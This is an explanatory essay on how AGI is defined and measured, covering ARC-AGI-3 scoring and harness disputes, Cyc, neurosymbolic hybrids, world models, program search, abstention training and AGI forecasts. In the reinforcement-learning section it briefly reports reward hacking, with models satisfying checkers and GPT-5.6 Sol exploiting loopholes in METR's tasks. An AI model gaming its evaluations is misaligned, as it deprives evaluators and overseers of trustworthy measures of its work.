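ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures.

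The benchmark has only 25 public games. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test and builds in a distribution shift.

ARC Prize scores learning by counting moves, since a player who tries things at random needs far more of them than one who has understood the game. For each level, it divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result. If the person took 10 moves and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25%. If the AI took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An AI can earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer moves than the person, which can make up for a lower score on another level of the same game. Even a score of 100% therefore doesn't mean the AI used fewer moves than people on every level.

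The "person" here is roughly the median of only those who completed the level. ARC Prize also accepts a game if two of ten testers finish it, though six or more finished many of the games. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people have finished each game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Failing one of these games is therefore often not a basic error.

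Counting moves also leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. An AI can think for any length of time between moves, and its score doesn't account for its training data, which may include thousands of other games. ARC Prize reasonably relies on the novelty of its own games to make that experience unhelpful, but this means an AI can match people on the test after taking in vastly more information than any person has.

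### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best model on the private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next generation, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that kept its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

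Later models show the same pattern. These scores come from ARC Prize and from Faisal's report of its December announcement:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

When its reasoning was kept and it ran at its maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this by writing itself short notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won.

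*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent with the same pattern. It cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and failed to clear the other 40. On a typical cleared level, it needed 77% as many moves as the human baseline, but the levels it cleared were probably the ones that suited it, so the 77% figure makes it look more efficient than it would be across all levels.

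Astra was much less efficient with money. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Was the test flawed, or is Astra fragile?

OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning a model like GPT-5.6 Sol does before each move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

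According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to report scores both with and without those settings, though it still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness.

There is a fairly strong case that the gap comes from a flaw in the test. No human tester had to forget their train of thought after every move. In an equivalent test for humans, a different person would make each move, knowing only the earlier moves and whatever the others wrote down. People would surely do worse at that too, although nobody seems to have measured how much worse.

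Astra's results at different effort settings also fit this explanation. With its reasoning kept, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much effort it put in. In the standard harness its scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. (The usual 37-point gap compares different settings. At the same "high" setting, the gap is 45 points.)

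Most of the difference between Astra's score and GPT-5.6 Sol's must come from the model, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's score to the harness. The harness contained no strategy for the games. It gave Astra back its own earlier reasoning, and the same kind of help had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the easier public games.

Other harnesses do supply a strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. With this harness, the same model scored 95.35% on the public games. They reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result, so the figure is somewhat generous. ARC Prize distrusts such results because it found that one specially designed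 harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. When a harness helps that selectively, part of the intelligence behind the score comes from the harness's designer.

The charge of fragility is still partly right. The standard harness lets a model keep any notes, so a system that could predict the loss of its reasoning could write down everything important beforehand. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra, because it scores 11 points higher in the standard harness even though its best score is slightly lower than Astra's. Models therefore differ in how well they work from notes, and any product that doesn't preserve a model's reasoning will depend on that ability.

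The 37-point gap counts as a lack of robustness only if the change that caused it should not affect performance. Losing one's train of thought after every move should affect performance, whether the player is a person or a machine. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of robustness than a similar drop caused by changing the colours in a game would be.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

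OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. ARC Prize largely agrees and calls the result a milestone, but it doesn't call Astra AGI. By its definition, an AGI could learn everything that people can learn, and just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3's games sample a narrow range of skills. Their rules never change, the same move in the same position always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. Learning to run a restaurant or look after a toddler has none of these features.

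Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was pleased to see a model build explicit symbolic models of the games, something he had spent years saying AI needed. He added that "what we don't know is how robust that capability is", and he expected plenty of problems in open-ended work. ARC Prize could test this robustness, for example by changing a rule halfway through a game.

ARC Prize makes a new test whenever AI catches up with people on the old one. This follows from a position Chollet has held openly, though critics can call it moving the goalposts. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Demis Hassabis has similarly proposed that experts should need months to find a flaw. Both standards depend on people searching for a system's weaknesses and failing to find them, so passing any one ARC benchmark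 can't prove that a system is AGI.

ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, may fit this position less well. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. Most people find that hard too. A system that fails such a test may fall short of a good scientist, the standard in Bennett's definition, without falling short of an ordinary adult.

### Does fast learning make a system dependable?

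Weak learning evidently doesn't cause all basic errors, because a system that learns new games faster than people would then make very few. In the month that Astra scored 99.9% on the games, where it is far ahead of people, it only matched the average person on SimpleBench's everyday trick questions, such as one about melting ice cubes.

The car wash question is a problem for the theory too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered it correctly on its own, but usually did when told to go through the situation step by step, so it had already learned what it needed and wasn't using it. Someone who agrees with Chollet could reply that combining familiar facts in an unfamiliar case is what he means by generalisation. That may be right, but then "weak learning" covers almost any mistake, and the claim that it causes basic errors becomes hard to test.

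Learning also needs feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen changes after every move, so a player soon finds out when an idea is wrong. A chatbot that gives a voter last year's registration deadline usually gets no feedback, so it has no chance to learn from the mistake, even if it can learn quickly.

Even with feedback, a fast learner may have to make a mistake once. That is harmless in a game, where the worst outcome is restarting the level and many of the games have an undo button. But an agent that tries a command at a company to find out what it does could delete the customer records, even though it learned efficiently, in one move. ARC Prize argues that counting moves also captures risk, because fewer moves mean less exposure to danger. But the score doesn't distinguish a reckless player from a careful one if both finish in the same number of moves.

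What the system learns also may not last. Frieder's agent, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, learns only by adding to its working memory and its files, and the model itself doesn't change. If someone deletes the files, the agent starts its next attempt without anything it learned and can repeat the same mistakes.

Fast learning could still make a system more dependable in a job where it gets prompt corrections and remembers them. To measure this, a tester could record how much practice the system needs before it gets a new task right 999 times out of 1,000, rather than how many moves it needs to finish a level once. The tester could also record how much harm the system does while learning. A trainee pharmacist has to meet a similar standard, and does most of the learning under supervision.

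## What each definition tells researchers to build

Someone who checks whether a system gets a task right 999 times out of 1,000 may pick a different winner from someone who counts its moves in an unfamiliar game. Each family of definitions therefore seems to recommend its own kind of research:

| Definition of AGI | Failure it counts | Benchmark it favours | System it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
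| Economic output | Paid work that a person still has to do or redo | Time horizons, and companies' records of finished tasks | Larger language models that learn by trial and error to work as agents |
| Match to human mental abilities | An ability well below that of an educated adult | The ten-ability score, and tests with videos and pictures | A language model plus whatever it lacks, such as lasting memory or a world model |
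| Efficiency of learning | Needing far more practice than a person | ARC-AGI | A program that searches for the rule behind each new task, or keeps learning during the test |
| Dependable performance | A mistake that nearly every adult would avoid | pass^k, everyday trick questions and adversarial tests | A hybrid with explicit knowledge and built-in checks, or a model that admits when it is unsure |

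The last column is the least certain, because a definition specifies what counts as success, but only experiments can show which kind of system achieves it.

### Cyc: common sense written by hand

In 1984 Doug Lenat set out to write down the everyday knowledge that a program like McCarthy's advice taker would need. His system, Cyc, is a database of statements in formal logic, with software that draws conclusions from them. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about $7 and, at 2,000 working hours a year, 8 minutes of work per rule.

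Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, which should have made each person-year far more productive. But the team wrote about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate Cyc's reasoning with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction. The conclusion is only probable, because most of the rules have exceptions, but a user can read every step and, if the conclusion is wrong, see which rule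 was at fault.

Cyc is supposed to prevent a whole class of basic errors with a single rule. For example, a rule that people can use a key only if they can reach it would block the bad advice about the shed and similar mistakes about garages, safes and diaries.

Reasoning from so many rules is slow. In a footnote, Lenat says the team had quietly turned off Cyc's general theorem prover about ten years earlier because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc instead uses about 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations. They often produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that small risks of error can add up over so many steps, as Yann LeCun argued about language models.

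Cyc found some paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted possible insider dealing by inferring that two people who had once sat together must know each other. But Cyc never ran on public benchmarks, according to a longer version of Liu's essay at neonvagabond.xyz, so outsiders can't tell how often it made basic errors. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that other researchers took little interest in Cyc partly because it was closed.

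Lenat and Marcus wanted to join Cyc to language models. They had received contradictory answers from ChatGPT, first that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc could check such answers, draw further conclusions from them and explain the reasoning. It could also generate millions of truths that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and models could train on these.

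The language model, in turn, could translate English into Cyc's logic. When the Cyc team had GPT-3 translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, except that the date had touched the object. Today's models would surely translate better, but Cyc would still depend on the translation, so an error there could make its answer wrong even if its reasoning was sound. The paper proposes a combined system but gives no error rates for one.

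### Marcus's four steps

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, had already argued for a broader kind of hybrid, in four steps:

- an architecture that combines neural networks with operations on symbols
- a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal
- the ability to reason with that knowledge
- cognitive models, which keep track of who and what is where, and which the system updates as things happen.

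Marcus illustrates the first step with a small experiment in which a simple neural network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. The network copies 1100 correctly, but given 1111 it returns 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every example. A program with the rule "return x" copies both correctly, because x can stand for any number. On this account, networks make basic errors because they learn what their examples have in common instead of the rule behind them.

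The fourth step addresses another kind of error. Marcus told GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaners and hadn't picked them up yet, then asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". A system with a record of where things are would only have to look up the answer.

He predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Language models have since become far better at such questions, which counts against the idea that engineers have to build internal models in. It doesn't quite refute his prediction, because language models may have formed internal models during training.

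### Proofs that a computer checks

Hybrids have had their clearest success in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. In 2024 AlphaProof and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

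It doesn't matter how many silly suggestions the network makes, because none of them ends up in a finished proof. But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Someone who formalised the shed problem but left out the fact that the key was inside could get a valid proof that unlocking the shed would work. Most everyday questions have no agreed premises, so a proof checker doesn't help with most basic errors.

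A hybrid can also use less energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes one by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly 100 times less than the language-model system they compared it with. He concedes that its designers built it for one purpose, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

### World models

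LeCun (2022) wrote in slides that "common sense is a collection of models of the world". In a paper that year, he proposed an agent built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. The agent would test actions in this model before taking them. If it simulated walking to the car wash, it would predict arriving without the car and reject the plan.

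Huxiu describes a 2024 study that supports LeCun's diagnosis. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, apparently because it had learned directions without learning an accurate map. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end.

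Yann LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA hides part of a video and predicts an abstract summary of the missing part rather than its exact pixels. It can therefore learn to predict where a passing car will be without also having to predict how each leaf of a tree will move.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. To choose a movement, the system samples 800 candidates, predicts the result of each, compares the results with a picture of the goal, and refines its choice over ten rounds. It makes the movement, looks again and plans the next one.

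In two labs where V-JEPA 2 had no training data, the arm it controlled picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. When the task was only to grasp the box, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 25% of trials, which is odd because moving the box also requires grasping it. Each task had only 20 trials, so chance may explain part of the difference.

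The robot still needed a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave it pictures of the intermediate stages. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked, whereas a person can still pick up a cup after moving their head.

Newer versions plan better but still struggle with long tasks. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that success on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects rose from 28.6% to 89.7%, but on long tasks only from 10.9% to 46.2%. In *LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a small JEPA trained on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* predicted the next five steps well and could reach nearby goals, but it couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle.

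### Does a world model know what is impossible?

Tests like IntPhys 2 can measure a world model's surprise, meaning how badly a video matches its predictions. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption that a model which has learned how the world works will find impossible events more surprising than possible ones. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small JEPA passes such a test, because its surprise rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place.

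Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, give reasons to doubt such results. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's surprise score was higher on average when the ball stopped, even in the platform videos, so a ball passing through a solid platform scored lower than one landing on it. With a cut-off chosen on other videos, the method labelled about 69% of the possible events as impossible. Changing only the colours also raised the error of the *LeWorldModel* system, so a high score needn't mean that anything impossible has happened.

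A model might contain physical knowledge that its surprise scores don't reflect, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal representations of other videos. The classifier distinguished possible from impossible events with about 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test that requires a system to match sights with sounds from the same physical event. The researchers' own JEPA averaged 65.5% on the main part of the test, compared with 65.3% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon and 84–99% for people.

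Google DeepMind's Genie instead generates the pictures themselves. The *Genie 4* page describes worlds that a user can create from text or an image and explore in real time. A session lasts about two minutes, twice as long as before, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). Google calls the system a "key stepping stone" to AGI, a claim that TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* disputes.

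*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Gemini guides the simulation and that Google acknowledges objects and details can drift over time. If a tower might appear while the user's back is turned, the simulation lacks the assumption that things stay as they are. And if a world model needs a language model's guidance, it is weak evidence that language models are a dead end.

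Huxiu also quotes Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. V-JEPA 2 and Genie 4 are both called world models, but they predict very different things.

### Larger models that learn by trial and error

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), takes the opposing view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Marcus quotes its main conclusion, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". If Sutton is right, researchers who write rules for sheds and car washes are wasting their time, because a larger model with more training will learn those rules.

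In the current version of this approach, a language model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this sort of training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more consistent. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but it has practically no chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If training raises its success rate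 to 95%, the chance of eight successes in a row rises to 66%. For a definition that requires dependable performance, that is a large improvement, even if the model has learned nothing new. But researchers at Nvidia found that longer training let a model solve problems its original version never solved, so greater consistency may not be the only benefit.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use reinforcement learning on their leading models, so the programme deserves some of the credit for most recent records, including GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its main failure is that models learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in METR's tasks so often that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for it. The programme also depends on answers that software can check, and no software can yet mark advice about a neighbour's shed, for example. Marcus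 objected in 2020 that Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games, whereas common sense is open-ended.

### Searching for a program

Chollet favours program search guided by a neural network, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue it. For an ARC puzzle, such a system looks for a short program that turns each example's input grid into its output grid, then runs that program on the new grid. This should prevent some basic errors because the system discards any program that gets an example wrong.

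The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 building blocks, there are 10 billion programs of five steps and 10^20 of ten steps. A language model can narrow the search by suggesting likely programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle, kept those that reproduced the examples, and solved about half of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

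A system can also adjust itself during the test, as the 2024 ARC competition entry did by training on each puzzle's examples. Small networks designed for these puzzles can also do well. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung built one that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. But it solves only the kinds of puzzle she trained it on.

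Both methods need examples or a score to check against. Someone who asks how to get a ladder out of a shed supplies neither. Even with examples, several programs may fit all of them but give different answers for the next case, and then the system has to guess which program the puzzle's author meant.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A more modest programme tries to stop the model from guessing, without changing what it knows. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in a 2025 OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that some falsehoods should be expected after a model's first stage of training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers instead of saying it doesn't know.

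Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

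which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how much the scoring matters:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it makes nearly three times as many false statements.

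Later results were mixed. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, about 53%, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining. The Princeton reliability study also found that many newer agents were worse than earlier ones at reporting lower confidence when they had failed.

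Abstention works only if the model has some sign that it might be wrong. A model that answers "walk" in five of ten runs of the car wash question could use that inconsistency as a reason to abstain, but one that answers "walk" every time, with three plausible reasons, has no such sign. Abstention therefore seems better suited to forgotten birthdays and registration deadlines than to the mistakes people usually mean when they say an AI lacks common sense. It also counts against a model under an economic definition, because a person has to do the work the model leaves undone.

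### Which programme raised the scores?

Several of these benchmarks came from researchers who expected a particular kind of system to do well on them:

| Benchmark | What its authors favoured | What achieved the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Explicit knowledge and reasoning | Language models trained on text |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Program search | Program search at first, then training during the test, then language models that reason at length |
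| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficient learning during play | General language models that keep notes |
| The sight-and-sound physics test | A JEPA | A tie between a JEPA and Gemini |
| V-JEPA 2's robot tasks | A JEPA | A JEPA |

Except in robotics, general language models have caught up with or overtaken the favoured approach. In mathematics they did so within a year. AlphaProof narrowly missed gold in 2024, and Gemini Deep Think won it in 2025 by working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Lean remains useful for checking proofs, as when Astra formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes solution.

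Definitions of AGI have never closely determined what researchers build. In 2020 Marcus presented "robust artificial intelligence" as a more modest goal than AGI. Such a system would reason as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult. Two years later he made reliability part of his definition of AGI but kept recommending the same research programme. Hassabis wouldn't call a system AGI while it makes mistakes on easy problems, and his laboratory has built systems as different as Gemini, AlphaProof and Genie. Chollet and LeCun both complain that language models need far too much data, but Chollet wants to build systems that search for programs, while LeCun wants to build systems that learn from video.

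A definition influences what researchers measure. Without a test that counts moves, nobody could have discovered that GPT-6 Astra learns games faster than people do. But the researchers who designed the test had no special advantage in building a system that could pass it.

### Does a model that runs code count as a hybrid?

The general models in that comparison now run programs, call proof checkers and work inside harnesses written by people, as well as predicting words. Marcus counts this as a victory for hybrids. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that the leading companies were quietly adopting the approach they had dismissed.

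Marcus makes the same case about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Its leaked source code includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then rules that McCarthy would have recognised. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and any model that runs code as hybrids.

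An anonymous commenter in an online discussion, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, calls this a surrender, arguing that if giving a model a Python interpreter is enough, the big companies have been "winning" for Marcus's side since 2022. It isn't entirely fair to say he has retreated to a weaker claim, because he wrote in 2018 that he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many. But someone on Sutton's side can reply that a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of car washes or keys, and that the model learned when to use it and what to write through general training.

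These systems differ in who supplied the symbols. In Cyc, people wrote the knowledge. In Claude Code, people wrote the rules that control the agent, while the model writes the programs it runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program and planned with it, people designed the procedure but the model discovered the rules. Marcus was right that explicit rules make a system more dependable at some tasks, such as copying binary numbers, but Sutton seems to have been right that people needn't write most of them. Claude Code is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests, because the fact that it has an if-then component doesn't show how much that component contributes. Measuring the contribution would require running the same model without the component and an older model with it.

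### Tests that could tell the programmes apart

Scores on published benchmarks can't separate these views very well, because companies train on similar tasks and borrow one another's methods. A fairer comparison would be to freeze a language model, a hybrid and a world model, then give all three a test written afterwards. The sight-and-sound physics test comes close. A specialist system only tied with Gemini, a general system, even though the specialist's creators had designed the test, but Gemini probably had far more training data and computing power. If specialist systems learn physics and not just videos, they should do better than language models when the objects, camera and sounds all change.

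Error rates on easy tasks would be still more informative. Mistakes about keys and car washes should keep becoming rarer as models grow if Sutton is right, but level off if Marcus is right that more examples can't replace the missing rules. A 2024 study in Nature by Lexin Zhou and colleagues seemed to support Marcus. They compared smaller and larger models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography questions. The larger models got more questions right overall, but they weren't fully reliable at any level of difficulty. They also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers as a result.

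The models in that study are now several generations old and didn't reason at length before answering. The rise in SimpleBench scores since then seems more favorable to Sutton's view, though training on similar questions may explain some of it. Newer models also differ from older ones in training methods and tools, not only in size. To isolate the effect of size, a company would have to train models of different sizes in the same way and test each one, with and without tools, on thousands of new easy questions. The questions would need to come in pairs where one detail changes the answer.

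The speed of any improvement matters too. Suppose a model gets 2% of easy questions wrong, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves that rate. The error rate would keep falling, as Sutton would expect, but getting it below 1 in 10,000 would take eight such increases, or 100 million times as much computing power. Anyone who wanted a dependable system sooner would need another method.

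## How the requirement changes forecasts

Two people can agree on how fast error rates are falling and still give dates for AGI that are years apart, if only one of them requires AGI to make no basic errors. Forecasting sites and bets have to write down their conditions, so readers can check which conditions require dependability.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two well-known questions about AGI. One is about "weakly general" AI. The other is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Each lists four conditions, which a single system must meet:

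| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score 75% in every subject of a large exam collection, and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
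| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

Only the weaker question tests common sense directly, using Winograd schemas, which several of their own promoters no longer trust. The stronger question relies on adversarial judges to expose a lack of common sense. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), argues that the Turing test is also the hardest part of the weaker question, because no other part is adversarial.

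The exam condition sets both a minimum average and a minimum score in each subject, so a high score in physics can't make up for a 40% in law. But neither question requires a system to succeed every time. For the two-hour Turing test, one well-designed demonstration is enough, even if the system would fail the next one.

In October 2025, the combined forecasts were August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI. By early December 2026, the Metaculus forecast for general AI had moved to 15 April 2030.

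Much of the six-year gap in the 2025 forecasts seems to reflect the expected wait for a robot that could build the model car, rather than the time needed to make an unreliable system dependable. In the month of those forecasts, forecasters expected an AI to pass a long adversarial Turing test in May 2029, over four years before their date for general AI, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The comparison is rough because only 175 people answered the Turing-test question, compared with about 1,800 for the other.

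### Has AI met three of the four conditions?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met every condition for weakly general AI except the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) lists his evidence: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT.

These results come from three different systems, but the question is about a single system. GPT-3's best published score on the schemas was 89.7%, just under the threshold. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute chats with non-expert judges. Newer models could surely do better on all three tests, but the SAT condition also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Today's models have very probably been trained on more than that, and their developers don't publish enough information for anyone to check. In the Turing test, a judge could identify most commercial models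 by asking for something they are trained to refuse. The weaker question might therefore remain unresolved for reasons that have little to do with basic errors.

The stronger question could be settled too easily. The version on Manifold, a prediction market, can be settled in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can vote. Greg Brockman's "I do think we're there" wouldn't count, because he didn't mention any of the conditions. A more careful statement from OpenAI might count before anyone outside the company had looked for the system's mistakes.

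### A forecast about research ability

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts milestones that are mostly about research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A second milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

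An AI could give foolish advice about sheds and still be a Superhuman AI Researcher. It would have to be dependable enough to run a research programme without people, but it might achieve this by repeating experiments and checking its own results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes closer to ruling out basic errors, because white-collar work includes answering the public's questions, though the phrase "virtually all" in its definition allows for some failures.

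On 10 November 2026 all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

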